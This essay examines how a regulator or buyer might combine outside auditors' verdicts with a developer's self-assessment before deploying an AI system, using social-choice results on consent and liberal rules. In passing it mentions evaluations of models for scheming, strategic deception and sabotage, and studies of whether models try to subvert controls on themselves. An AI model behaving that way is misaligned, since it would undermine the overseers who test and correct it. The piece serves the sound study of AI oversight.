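# Combining independent auditors' verdicts with a developer's self-assessment when deciding whether an AI system may be deployed

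## The decision, the auditors' verdicts and the developer's own claim

Before a company releases a powerful AI system, its own staff test the system for dangers, and outside organisations increasingly do the same. The testers do not always agree. Suppose a developer says its new system is fit for deployment. Two outside organisations that have examined the system agree, but a third does not. A regulator, a company board, or perhaps a hospital considering buying the system must then turn these four opinions into one decision.

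The outcome depends on the rule this person applies, which the four opinions don't determine. If only the outsiders vote and a majority suffices, the system passes by two to one. If the developer also votes, it passes by three to one. If each outsider has a veto, it fails. If the developer's word is final, it passes whatever the outsiders say.

An *auditor* is any body outside the developer that examines an AI system and gives a verdict on it. Many such bodies prefer to call themselves evaluators, assessors or reviewers. A *self-assessment* is a developer's statement about whether its system meets the requirements for deployment. It becomes a *self-certification* when a law or formal procedure gives it effect.

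### Who gives verdicts, and what they see

The developer's safety team usually knows the system best, since it works alongside the people who train it. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, write in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that internal safety tests inform whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards to release with it. When they call a model safer than its predecessor, they mean that it scored better on a set of tests that somebody built, and they acknowledge that the claim is poor if the tests are poor. Outsiders also worry that companies are "checking their own homework", as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) put it in *Frontier AI Auditing*. This practice has a patchy record in other industries.

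Private auditors' access ranges from a single document to most of what an employee sees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable ("frontier") models, publishes its terms of engagement, and its work with Anthropic in 2026 covers most of that range. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before release through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model, and ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic. METR also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. They call their review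 "relatively lightweight" and disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has "employee-like access", so that evaluators can come closer to understanding the company's systems as well as the company does. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work for Anthropic as evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anyone combining this verdict with others therefore knows much less than METR did and must take part of the verdict on trust.

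OpenAI set up its own scheme the same month. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the organisations whose staff would work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually exact terms. For six weeks, the nonprofit's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal to OpenAI, and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can also read selected alignment tests, many transcripts, and the documents of OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They cannot publish results about internal-only models. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot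 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

People disagree about how much access auditors need. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people.

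Government institutes examine some of the same models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British AI safety institutes alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates. Other kinds of auditor may follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists proposals for private organisations that would certify models against set requirements, for a single testing body, and for a government office that would approve systems before release. A few laws already require audits for particular uses, such as hiring tools in New York City.

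A developer can also end an auditor's access before the auditor reaches a verdict. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the auditor access to internal models and non-public information. Each company could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. All four stayed, but a reader who finds three verdicts on a system would want to know whether a fourth auditor had started work without finishing.

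Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how little the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and at the highest it could rule out any significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they placed the best practice at the time at level 1 and thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. METR has since had employee-like access, which looks closer to level 2.

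### What an outside assessment is for

Auditors with different access often do different jobs. *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, distinguishes three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum writes from the developers' perspective and regards outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, never a replacement.

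*Confirmation* means checking the developer's own assessment, and it comes in three forms.

- In *replication*, the auditor runs the developer's tests again. Auditors seldom repeat everything. They concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. They need a nearly identical version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get. Replication can expose coding errors, or a result that changes when somebody rewords the prompt slightly.
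- In a *methodology review*, the auditor runs nothing and asks whether the tests measure what they should. A quiz on pathogens might measure the ability to make a biological weapon, or it might only measure knowledge of microbiology. A reviewer can spot that on paper, but will miss a mistake that somebody made in running the quiz.
- A *holistic review* follows the whole argument from the evidence to the conclusion that the system is safe. Reviewers look for missing steps and for familiar fallacies, such as treating the absence of evidence of danger as evidence that there is none. Their weakness is that documents describe how safeguards ought to work, which may not be how they work under attack.

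In *robustness* assessments, auditors use their own methods. They may design new tests of what the model can do, or try to break its safeguards as an attacker would. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended testing that supplements its internal evaluations. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests in areas including deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. The Frontier Model Forum observes that agreement between independent parties who used different methods strengthens confidence in a system's safety.

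*Supplementation* means that outsiders help a developer with its own testing. A developer without enough biologists might hire some to design a test, or bring in extra staff at a busy time. The Forum thinks outsiders are particularly useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a government institute would be an obvious candidate. Helping to build the developer's test is not the same as giving a verdict on the system, so it would be a mistake to count someone who did so as one more auditor in favour.

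When combining verdicts, the most important distinction is between an opinion on the developer's report and a fresh test of the system. A reviewer judges whether the report's evidence supports its conclusion, and may see more than the public does. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers could also draw on material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But a reviewer still relies largely on evidence that the developer chose to gather. Someone who runs a fresh test examines what the system does, and can find things that the developer never looked for.

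An auditor can agree with a report's conclusion while finding its evidence inadequate. METR (2026) did so in the original version of that review, on the strength of other evidence. Running new tests also has limits. METR's tasks were not enough to establish an upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do, and METR based its view that the model was roughly on trend partly on information from Anthropic. So even auditors who run their own tests may rely on information from the developer, and their approval may rest partly on the developer's own claim.

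Auditors also do not always answer the decision-maker's question, and verdicts can be counted only if everyone has answered the same one. When Apollo Research assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it examined strategic deception, scheming (the covert pursuit of aims that the developers do not share) and sabotage. Nobody could infer anything about biological weapons from a clean result in those areas. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. That verdict is a yes if the question is whether the models were acceptably safe, but closer to a no if the question is whether Anthropic had read its own warning signs correctly.

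### What a combining rule is supposed to get right

A system *qualifies* when a stated rule accepts it for a stated deployment. The same model might qualify for use by a few vetted laboratories but not for public release, where far more people will try to misuse it. It might also qualify under majority voting but not under a veto.

A rule can make two kinds of error. A *false clearance* is accepting a system that is unsafe for the stated deployment, and a *false block* is refusing one that is safe for it. Refusing every system would prevent all false clearances but block every safe system, and accepting every system would do the reverse. Any serious rule therefore trades one error against the other, and a sensible trade depends on how bad each would be.

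All this assumes that the rule is meant to find out something about the system. It might instead be meant to settle who has the right to decide. When a patient has a suspicious scan, whether there is a tumour is a question of fact, so the patient's opinion matters only as evidence, and it is probably weak evidence compared with a radiologist's. But the patient has the right to decide whether to have the operation, even if they are a poor judge of medicine.

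A developer's self-assessment could count as evidence or as the exercise of a right. If it is evidence, it should get more weight the more accurate it is, and the assessment of a developer that approves everything it builds deserves hardly any. A right to a say would give the assessment weight regardless of its accuracy, but then somebody has to explain why the developer should hold that right over a system whose failures may harm other people. Arguments for such a right go wrong when they rely on reasons for treating the assessment as evidence, such as how well developers know their own systems.

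### A panel with fixed numbers

A small example makes it possible to compare rules exactly. One developer and three auditors judge each system, and one system in ten is unsafe for the deployment in question. Everyone answers yes (fit to deploy) or no, with these probabilities:

| | Yes to a safe system | Yes to an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Each auditor | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The developer | 0.99 | 0.9 |

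Deployment is worth its risk only if the probability that the system is unsafe is below 1%. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for METR, Anthropic or anyone else. They describe auditors who are decent but fallible, and a developer who almost always says the system is safe.

The 1% limit depends on how much worse the decision-maker considers a false clearance than a false block. Let *B* be the benefit of deploying a safe system, which is lost in a false block, and let *H* be the net harm of deploying an unsafe one. If the system is unsafe with probability *p*, deployment is worthwhile on average when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, which means when *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *H*). This limit equals 1% when *H* is 99 times *B*, so the decision-maker in the example regards one false clearance as equally bad as 99 false blocks. Someone who feared accidents less would set a higher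 limit and might prefer a different rule, even if they agreed with the decision-maker about the auditors.

Suppose the panel reviews 1,000 systems, 900 of them safe and 100 unsafe. A single auditor clears, on average, 810 of the safe systems and 20 of the unsafe ones. About 2.4% of the systems it clears are therefore unsafe, which is well below the original 10% but still more than twice the limit. The auditor also blocks 90 safe systems. The developer approves 891 safe systems and 90 unsafe ones, so about 9.2% of the systems it approves are unsafe, only slightly less than the original 10%. On these numbers, no single approval is enough, and the decision-maker has to combine several.

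The simplest way to combine the verdicts assumes that the auditors err independently, meaning that among unsafe systems, one auditor's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and likewise among safe ones. This assumption is optimistic, because the auditors may all have read the same report from the developer.

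## Voting rules that give the self-assessment a fixed weight

A decision-maker who doesn't know how often each party errs can still decide in advance how many votes to give the developer's verdict. Economists have studied such rules since the 1990s, but to answer a different question: how a group should decide which of its members have some quality when each member has an opinion about everyone, including themselves. They have proved which rules meet a few simple requirements, and each of those rules gives the self-assessment a definite weight.

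### Who belongs to the group?

In *On the Question "Who is a J?"* (1997), the philosopher Kasher and the economist Rubinstein treated collective identity as a problem of this sort. Some of their cases have legal consequences. Somebody must determine who is a Sikh before Sikhs can be the guardians of certain temples, and who is a Jew before Israel's Law of Return can let Jews naturalise. Kasher and Rubinstein assume that a rule can use only what the members of the society think of themselves and one another.

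Write each opinion as 1 (qualified) or 0 (not qualified) and arrange the opinions in a square matrix *P*, where *P*(*i*, *j*) is person *i*'s opinion of person *j*. One of Kasher and Rubinstein's examples has three people. Call them Ann, Ben and Cara:

| | About Ann | About Ben | About Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's opinions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's opinions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cara's opinions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

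Each row holds one person's opinions, and each column holds everybody's opinions of one person. The diagonal holds the self-assessments. Ann and Ben consider themselves qualified, and Cara does not. A *qualification rule* is a function *F* that turns any such matrix *P* into a list of decisions, with *F*ⱼ(*P*) = 1 if person *j* qualifies and 0 otherwise.

Kasher and Rubinstein impose five axioms on the rule.

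- *Consensus*: a person whom everybody approves qualifies, and a person whom nobody approves does not.
- *Symmetry*: if two people hold matching opinions and everyone else has the same opinion of both, either both qualify or neither does.
- *Monotonicity*: a person who qualifies still qualifies if somebody else comes round to approving them, and losing an approval never helps.
- *Independence*: a person's result depends only on the opinions about that person and on which other people qualify.
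- *The liberal principle*: if at least one person considers themselves qualified, somebody must qualify. If at least one person considers themselves unqualified, not everybody can qualify.

Kasher and Rubinstein prove that only the *liberal rule*, under which each person's self-assessment settles their own case, satisfies all five axioms. This holds even though the liberal principle looks weak. The principle doesn't require that the person who makes the claim be the one who qualifies, and it matters only when a rule would otherwise accept nobody or everybody.

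Suppose that some other rule satisfies the axioms and turns Dan down although he approves himself. If we remove every approval he has from other people, he still fails, by monotonicity. Let *M* be the set of people who qualify at this point. Now consider a second set of opinions, in which Dan and each member of *M* approve only themselves, and everyone else approves no one. By consensus, nobody outside *M* qualifies except perhaps Dan. By symmetry, Dan and the members of *M* all get the same result. They can't all fail, because then nobody would qualify, which would violate the liberal principle. So Dan qualifies. But in both situations only Dan approves Dan, and the same other people qualify, so by independence his result should be the same, which is a contradiction. A mirror-image argument covers people who disapprove themselves.

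Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"*, found a flaw in Kasher and Rubinstein's argument that all five of their axioms are necessary. The argument relied on five examples, but the ones for consensus and monotonicity violate other axioms as well. Sung and Dimitrov showed that these examples can't be repaired, because symmetry, independence and the liberal principle already imply consensus and monotonicity. The main theorem still holds and is stronger, since those three axioms are enough to make the self-assessment decisive.

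Kasher and Rubinstein call their analysis a purely logical exercise, so it is not an argument for trusting self-assessments. They compare it with Arrow's theorem, which shows that only dictatorship satisfies a few reasonable-looking conditions on voting. Nobody reads that theorem as support for dictators. Anyone who dislikes the liberal rule in a particular case can look for the axiom they reject. The obvious candidate is the liberal principle, which Kasher and Rubinstein think fairness may require for political groups but not for professional ones. Without it, other rules become possible, including one that accepts only people whom everybody approves.

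### Consent rules

In *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, Samet and Schmeidler (1998) dropped the liberal principle and looked for rules between self-assessment and majority vote. They observe that in a liberal democracy, people decide for themselves which books to read, while roughly a majority decides who becomes president. Other matters fall in between. For example, people can't put themselves on the presidential ballot alone, but they need only a fairly small group of supporters, not a majority.

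Two whole numbers, *s* and *t*, define each of their *consent rules*. Under the rule f(s,t):

- A candidate that approves itself qualifies if and only if at least *s* members approve it, itself included.
- A candidate that disapproves itself fails if and only if at least *t* members disapprove it, itself included.

A candidate's yes therefore needs the consent of *s* − 1 others, and a no needs that of *t* − 1 others. Without it, the result is the opposite of what the candidate said. The liberal rule is f(1,1), which requires no consent either way.

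In a group of *n* members, *s* + *t* must be at most *n* + 2. Yang and Dimitrov (2018) note in *How hard is it to control a group?* that monotonicity depends on this limit. (Their own subject is how an outsider could change the result by adding or removing voters.) Take a group of four and the rule f(4,3), which exceeds the limit by one. Suppose two of the other three members approve a candidate. If the candidate disapproves itself, there are two disapprovals, fewer than the three needed to exclude it, so it qualifies. If it instead approves itself, it needs four approvals and has only three, so its own approval disqualifies it.

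The same comparison gives the general limit. Let *b* be the number of other members who approve the candidate. If the candidate disapproves of itself, there are *n* − *b* disapprovals, so it qualifies when *b* is at least *n* − *t* + 1. If it approves of itself, it qualifies when *b* is at least *s* − 1. Switching its own vote from no to yes must never disqualify it, so any *b* that is enough after a no must also be enough after a yes. This requires *s* − 1 ≤ *n* − *t* + 1, or *s* + *t* ≤ *n* + 2.

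Samet and Schmeidler derive their rules from four axioms, some of which are stricter than their namesakes in Kasher and Rubinstein.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | More approvals never cost anyone their place | If *P* ≥ *P*′ in every entry, then *F*(*P*) ≥ *F*(*P*′) |
| Independence | Only opinions about a candidate affect its result | If *P* and *P*′ have the same column *j*, then *F*ⱼ(*P*) = *F*ⱼ(*P*′) |
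| Symmetry | Names don't matter | *F*(π*P*) = π*F*(*P*) for every reshuffling π of the names, where (π*P*)(*i*, *j*) = *P*(π(*i*), π(*j*)) |
| Duality | Asking who is unqualified gives the same answer as asking who is qualified | *F*(1 − *P*) = 1 − *F*(*P*), where 1 − *P* swaps every 0 and 1 |

The proof adds the axioms one at a time. Independence means that a candidate's result depends only on its own column. Symmetry means that only the candidate's own opinion *a* and the number *b* of others who approve matter, and that the same function *g*(*a*, *b*) gives every candidate's result. By monotonicity, if a certain number of approvals is enough, any larger number is too. A candidate that approves itself therefore qualifies if at least *s* − 1 others approve it, and a candidate that disapproves itself is excluded if at least *t* − 1 others disapprove. (If no number suffices, *s* or *t* equals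 *n* + 1.) The limit on *s* + *t* follows from applying monotonicity to the candidate's own vote.

The argument so far produces the whole family *f*(*s*, *t*) without using duality. Duality adds the condition that reversing every opinion must reverse the result, so *g*(*a*, *b*) + *g*(1 − *a*, *n* − 1 − *b*) = 1. A candidate's yes must then require exactly as much consent as its no, so *s* = *t*, and the limit becomes *s* ≤ *n*/2 + 1.

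The 1998 paper has only this one-parameter family. *Between liberalism and democracy* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2003), the version in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, allows different quotas for yes and no. According to *Individual Powers and Social Consent* (Ju, 2006), its first theorem rests on monotonicity, independence and symmetry. For a group of four, those three axioms permit 15 rules, including two that ignore all opinions, one accepting everyone and the other no one. Adding duality leaves only three. A safety regulator may well want to consider the other twelve, since duality makes it exactly as hard to show that a system is fit as to show that it is unfit. The decision-maker in the running example, who regards one false clearance as being as bad as 99 false blocks, has no reason to want equal difficulty.

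Samet and Schmeidler trace the separate weight on self-assessment to the symmetry axiom, although none of the four axioms mentions self-assessment. Under symmetry, two people can swap names only if they swap them both as voters and as candidates, so each person stays linked to the question about themselves. A rule may use that link but doesn't have to. If a rule also had to give the same result when voters swapped ballots and the candidates stayed put, then under duality the only possible rule would be simple majority voting for odd *n*, and no rule would be possible for even *n*.

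Cho and Saporiti (2015), in *Incentives, Fairness, and Efficiency in Group Identification*, reach the same family by asking when voters have no reason to misreport their opinions. They assume that each voter wants the decision on each candidate to match the voter's own opinion. Voters then never gain by misreporting if and only if the rule satisfies monotonicity and independence, and adding symmetry leaves only the consent rules. An auditor who simply wants unfit systems refused therefore has no reason to exaggerate under any of these rules. The result does not rule out misreporting by a developer that privately thinks its system is unfit but wants to release it anyway, because that developer doesn't want the decision to match its opinion.

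### How many votes the developer has

The parameters *s* and *t* are easier to understand as votes. Samet and Schmeidler show that any consent rule with *s* = *t* is equivalent to a weighted majority vote in which the candidate has *n* − 2*s* + 2 votes and everyone else has one. The total, 2*n* − 2*s* + 1, is always odd, so there are no ties.

A similar translation works when *s* and *t* differ. The candidate gets *n* + 2 − *s* − *t* votes, everyone else gets one, and approval requires at least *n* − *t* + 1 votes in favour. A candidate that votes for itself then needs at least *s* − 1 others in favour, and one that votes against itself needs at least *n* − *t* + 1, as f(s,t) requires. The limit on *s* + *t* keeps the weight of the candidate's vote from being negative.

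In the running panel, the developer takes the part of the candidate and the three auditors are the other members, so *n* = 4. Only the column about the developer's system matters, since nobody is asking whether the auditors are fit for deployment. Duality allows three rules:

- Under f(1,1) the developer has four votes against the auditors' three, and decides alone.
- Under f(2,2) it has two votes out of five. Its yes needs the agreement of one auditor, and only all three auditors together can overrule its no.
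- Under f(3,3) it has no votes, and a majority of the auditors decides.

No rule with *s* = *t* gives the developer exactly one vote here, because four equal votes could split two against two, and settling that tie requires breaking duality. Both f(3,2) and f(2,3) give everyone one vote, but the system needs three of the four votes under f(3,2) and only two under f(2,3).

The lopsided rules f(3,1) and f(4,1) break duality more sharply. With *t* = 1, the developer's no is final, while its yes needs the support of two auditors under f(3,1) and of all three under f(4,1). Ju gives a similar constitutional example, the American president's power to make treaties, which requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The senators cannot make a treaty that the president doesn't want. Developers already have much the same power, because a company that considers its system unfit can keep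 it off the market. The rule f(4,1) is unanimity among all four. Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019), in *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems*, point out that unanimity is always the consent rule f(n,1), and that its opposite, f(1,n), accepts any candidate with at least one approval from anyone.

The table below applies the main rules to the panel. Its last column gives the decision in the case that opened the discussion.

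| Rule | Developer's votes | Votes needed | Auditors needed if developer says yes | Auditors needed if developer says no | Developer yes, two auditors yes, one no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1,1) | 4 | 4 | none | cannot qualify | qualifies |
| f(2,2) | 2 | 3 | one | three | qualifies |
| f(3,3) | 0 | 2 | two | two | qualifies |
| f(3,2) | 1 | 3 | two | three | qualifies |
| f(3,1) | 2 | 4 | two | cannot qualify | qualifies |
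| f(4,2) | 0 | 3 | three | three | fails |
| f(4,1) | 1 | 4 | three | cannot qualify | fails |

The table includes all the rules from the opening example. A majority of the outsiders is f(3,3), a majority that includes the developer is f(3,2), a veto for each outsider is f(4,2), and a final say for the developer is f(1,1). The system qualifies under every rule with *s* of 3 or less, whether the developer has four votes or none. In this case, the outcome depends on whether one auditor's objection is enough to stop deployment, not on how much the developer's verdict counts.

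The developer's weight matters more when most auditors disagree with its assessment. If the developer and one auditor say yes and two auditors say no, the system still qualifies under f(2,2), but it fails under f(3,3) and f(3,1). The result also depends on how many votes the system needs. The developer has two votes under both f(2,2) and f(3,1), but the system needs three votes under f(2,2) and four under f(3,1), so f(3,1) requires a second auditor to agree with the developer.

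On the panel's error rates, f(2,2) is a poor choice for anyone who worries about accidents. If everyone errs independently, an unsafe system can qualify in two ways. The developer and at least one auditor approve it, with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.8³) ≈ 0.439, or the developer disapproves it and all three auditors approve it, with probability 0.1 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.001. The rule rarely blocks a safe system (about 3 in 900), but it clears about 44 of every 100 unsafe ones, more than twice the 20 that a single auditor would clear alone. The fault lies in giving the developer a fixed two votes, because that weight would be the same for a scrupulous developer as for one that approves nine tenths of its unsafe systems.

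### Rules in rounds and rules that rest on one vote

A consent rule counts all the opinions about a candidate at once. Two other rules build up the qualified set in rounds. Kasher and Rubinstein discuss a version that Kasher had proposed earlier, which later authors call the *consensus-start-respecting rule*. It starts with the people everybody approves, and each round adds anyone whom at least one qualified person approves, until a round adds nobody. The *liberal-start-respecting rule*, which Yang and Dimitrov define alongside it, works the same way but starts with everyone who approves themselves.

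In the example of Ann, Ben and Cara, the consensus-start and liberal-start rules both qualify Cara, although she and Ben think she shouldn't qualify. Everybody approves Ann, so the consensus-start rule begins with her, and her approval of Ben and Cara qualifies them in the next round. The liberal-start rule begins with Ann and Ben, and Ann's approval then adds Cara. Under the liberal rule, or by a majority vote of all three, only Ann and Ben would qualify.

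Both rules violate the stricter independence axiom of Samet and Schmeidler, because a person's result can depend on what people think of somebody else. In the running panel, the liberal-start rule accepts the system as soon as the developer says yes. The consensus-start rule can't begin with the system, because one auditor objects, and the four verdicts alone don't determine whether it is accepted later. If the panel also voted on the auditors' standing, and everybody accepted an auditor who had approved the system, that auditor's approval would be enough to let it in. Kasher intended his method to treat all opinions fairly at the outset, and it satisfies all of Kasher and Rubinstein's axioms except the liberal principle. However, it allows one well-regarded member to outweigh all the objectors.

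A different kind of requirement also leads to the liberal rule. Miller (2006), in *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification*, considers qualifications with two parts. Voters could decide who is an officer and a gentleman in a single vote, or they could vote separately on who is an officer and who is a gentleman and take the names on both lists. His axiom of *meet separability* requires the two methods to give the same list. *Join separability* requires the same for qualifications joined by "or", so the people voted to be Iberian must be exactly those voted to be Spanish or voted to be Portuguese.

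Majority voting fails the first test. Suppose one voter thinks Bob is an officer but not a gentleman, a second thinks he is a gentleman but not an officer, and a third thinks he is both. Bob wins each separate vote by two to one, but loses the vote on whether he is both by two to one. Miller proves that among rules under which everyone's result depends on the votes, only *one-vote rules* pass both tests. Under these rules, a single opinion settles each person's case, and it need not be about that person. For example, Alice might qualify if and only if Bob approves Charlie. Apart from the liberal rule and the rules that ignore all votes, every consent rule fails at least one of the tests.

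The one-vote rules include dictatorship, where the same person decides every case. Miller (2008), in *Group Identification*, shows that if the rule must not depend on people's names, the only one-vote rule left is self-identification, which is the liberal rule. *Multinary group identification* (2017) extends the theory to three or more groups. A panel would need this extension if it sorted systems into those fit for public release, those fit only for vetted users and those unfit for either. The paper's axioms, which include symmetry, again leave only the liberal rule, so a panel that wants several grades of approval and some say for its auditors must give up at least one of the axioms.

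## Why rules for people judging one another do not carry over to AI systems

The consent rules, and the theorems behind them, assume that the voters are also the candidates. That is true when a nation decides who belongs to it, but not when a panel examines an AI system, because the system has no vote and the auditors are not being judged. In the running example, the developer took its system's place as the candidate, and its verdict carried special weight only for that reason.

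### When the judges are not candidates

Samet and Schmeidler discuss this case themselves. If one set of people judges a separate set of candidates, the table of opinions has no diagonal, so it contains no self-assessments. Monotonicity, independence and duality carry over unchanged. Symmetry doesn't, because it concerns people who are both voters and candidates, and here nobody is both. Two separate axioms take its place:

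- *Anonymity*: if the judges swap ballots, every decision stays the same.
- *Neutrality*: if two candidates swap the opinions about them, they also swap results.

With *n* judges, independence means that only the opinions about a candidate affect its result, and anonymity means that only the number of approvals, *b*, matters. Neutrality applies the same test to every candidate, and monotonicity makes that test a threshold. Duality requires that *b* approvals be enough exactly when *n* − *b* are not. For odd *n*, the only threshold that works is (*n* + 1)/2, a simple majority. For even *n*, no threshold works, because a tie would have to be both enough and not enough. With three auditors, two approvals are therefore enough, and the developer's verdict plays no part.

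Adding the developer as a fourth judge doesn't restore its special weight, because anonymity requires a rule to count its verdict the same as an auditor's. Also, with four judges, no rule satisfies all the axioms. Anyone who wants to give the developer more weight than an auditor has to drop anonymity and justify singling out the developer.

Ju makes this choice explicit in a more general model, where the issues are separate from the people. A function called a *linkage* assigns each issue to a person, and Ju's version of symmetry requires equal treatment of people and their issues under at least one linkage. The only rules that satisfy this symmetry, monotonicity and independence give somebody a power over each issue, which takes effect if enough others consent. Under some of these rules, everyone has the same power. Almost any linkage is possible, and in Ju's motivating example each issue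 is linked to somebody who specialises in it. So if the issue is whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the special weight could just as well go to an auditor who specialises in biosecurity. Under f(2,2), that auditor would have two votes and the developer one.

### Who is the "self"?

Samet and Schmeidler think some links between a person and an issue are hard to deny. If Adam changes his name to Barry, Adam's reading a book becomes Barry's reading it, and nobody can detach the reading from the reader. Ownership is easier to deny, because we can easily imagine a society in which my apple belongs to somebody else. A right over the apple therefore needs an argument, such as Locke's appeal to the work the owner put in. A developer's link to its system looks much more like an owner's link to an apple, since the company can sell the system, license it, or publish it for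 anyone to run. Samet and Schmeidler add that a meaningful link may be the basis for a liability instead of a right.

A person has only one opinion of themselves, but a company may have several of its system, so it is also unclear whose opinion would count as the self-assessment. Taken literally, it would be the model's, since the model is what is being judged. Anyone can ask a model whether it is safe to deploy, but its answer is a product of the training that the auditors are examining, so it is one more output to test. Within the company, the safety team knows the test results best, while the management usually makes the decision and gains from a release. Suppose the safety team says no, the management says yes, and two of the three auditors are in favour. Under f(2,2), the system qualifies if the management speaks for the developer and fails if the safety team does.

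Fioravanti and Tohmé show that symmetry can lead to self-assessment even from an axiom that seems to oppose it. The axiom gives everyone the final say over somebody, not necessarily themselves, as when parents decide whether a baby goes on a rollercoaster. Two people can't both have the final say over the same person, since they might disagree, so the axiom matches each person with exactly one person, who may be themselves. In a group of more than two, adding Kasher and Rubinstein's symmetry axiom leaves only the liberal rule, under which each person has the final say over themselves. An auditor and an AI system are not symmetric in this way, so the result does not carry over to them.

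### Self-determination

Samet and Schmeidler also derive the liberal rule from the political principle that a people may govern itself. Applying this principle requires first deciding who belongs to the people, and it seems circular to let the members decide. Samet and Schmeidler use the example of Hobbits and offer two ways to avoid this circularity.

- *Exclusive self-determination*: once a rule has picked out the Hobbits, non-Hobbits can change their opinions about Hobbits without affecting the result.
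- *Affirmative self-determination*: the rule picks out the same people as Hobbits and as definers of Hobbits. In symbols, *F*(*P*) = *F*(*P*ᵗ), where *P*ᵗ is the table of opinions with its rows and columns exchanged.

Either axiom, combined with monotonicity, independence and duality, leaves only the liberal rule. To prove this for the affirmative version, suppose Kim approves of herself. By independence, her opinions of other people don't affect her own result, so let her approve of everyone. Exchanging rows and columns turns Kim's opinions of everyone into everyone's opinions of Kim. Everyone now approves of her, so she qualifies by monotonicity and duality. By affirmative self-determination, she must also have qualified before the exchange, whatever the others thought of her. By duality, someone who disapproves of themselves does not qualify.

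In *On the characterization of liberalism by Samet and Schmeidler*, Ju (2013) reports that the journal version of the theorems uses non-degeneracy instead of the 1998 paper's duality. Non-degeneracy roughly requires that opinions make some difference. Ju also shows that dropping monotonicity allows other rules under which only a person's own opinion matters, including a perverse one that accepts exactly those people who disapprove of themselves.

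Exclusive self-determination and affirmative self-determination are axioms for people judging one another, and neither makes sense for a panel of auditors. An auditor is never a qualified AI system, so it is always an outsider, and exclusive self-determination would make its objections to any qualified system irrelevant. Affirmative self-determination would require a table of AI systems' verdicts on their auditors.

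The theorems may be more relevant to an industry that wants to decide for itself which of its members are trustworthy. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan by the three companies to create a safety standards body without government oversight. If such a body ignored outsiders' opinions of its accepted members and satisfied the other axioms, each company would certify itself. The body could avoid this, for instance by letting members overrule one another, but it would then violate at least one of the axioms.

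### Does a developer have a right to decide?

Samet and Schmeidler say their model could apply to both the choice of books and the right to drive a car on public roads, and deployment is more like driving. If a system helps someone break into a hospital's network, the patients bear much of the harm. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz defines that principle as giving everyone affected by a decision a right to participate in a procedure governing it. Stilz is examining problems with the principle, particularly its use in redrawing political borders, and her definition leaves open whether votes should be equal or proportional to the stakes. Either way, a developer would share the decision about deployment with others affected by it.

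The liberal rule can leave even the developers worse off. Samet and Schmeidler show this with two people who each care more about what the other reads than about what they read themselves. Two competing developers are in the same position if each would rather release its own system, whatever the other does, but cares even more that the other doesn't release. Under the liberal rule both release, although both would have preferred that neither did. Samet and Schmeidler prove that this can't happen if everyone cares first about their own case. That assumption is reasonable for reading books but not for products that may harm outsiders. Ju finds a related problem under simple preferences, where a rule that is efficient, independent and symmetric can let someone exercise a special power only with the consent of about half the group.

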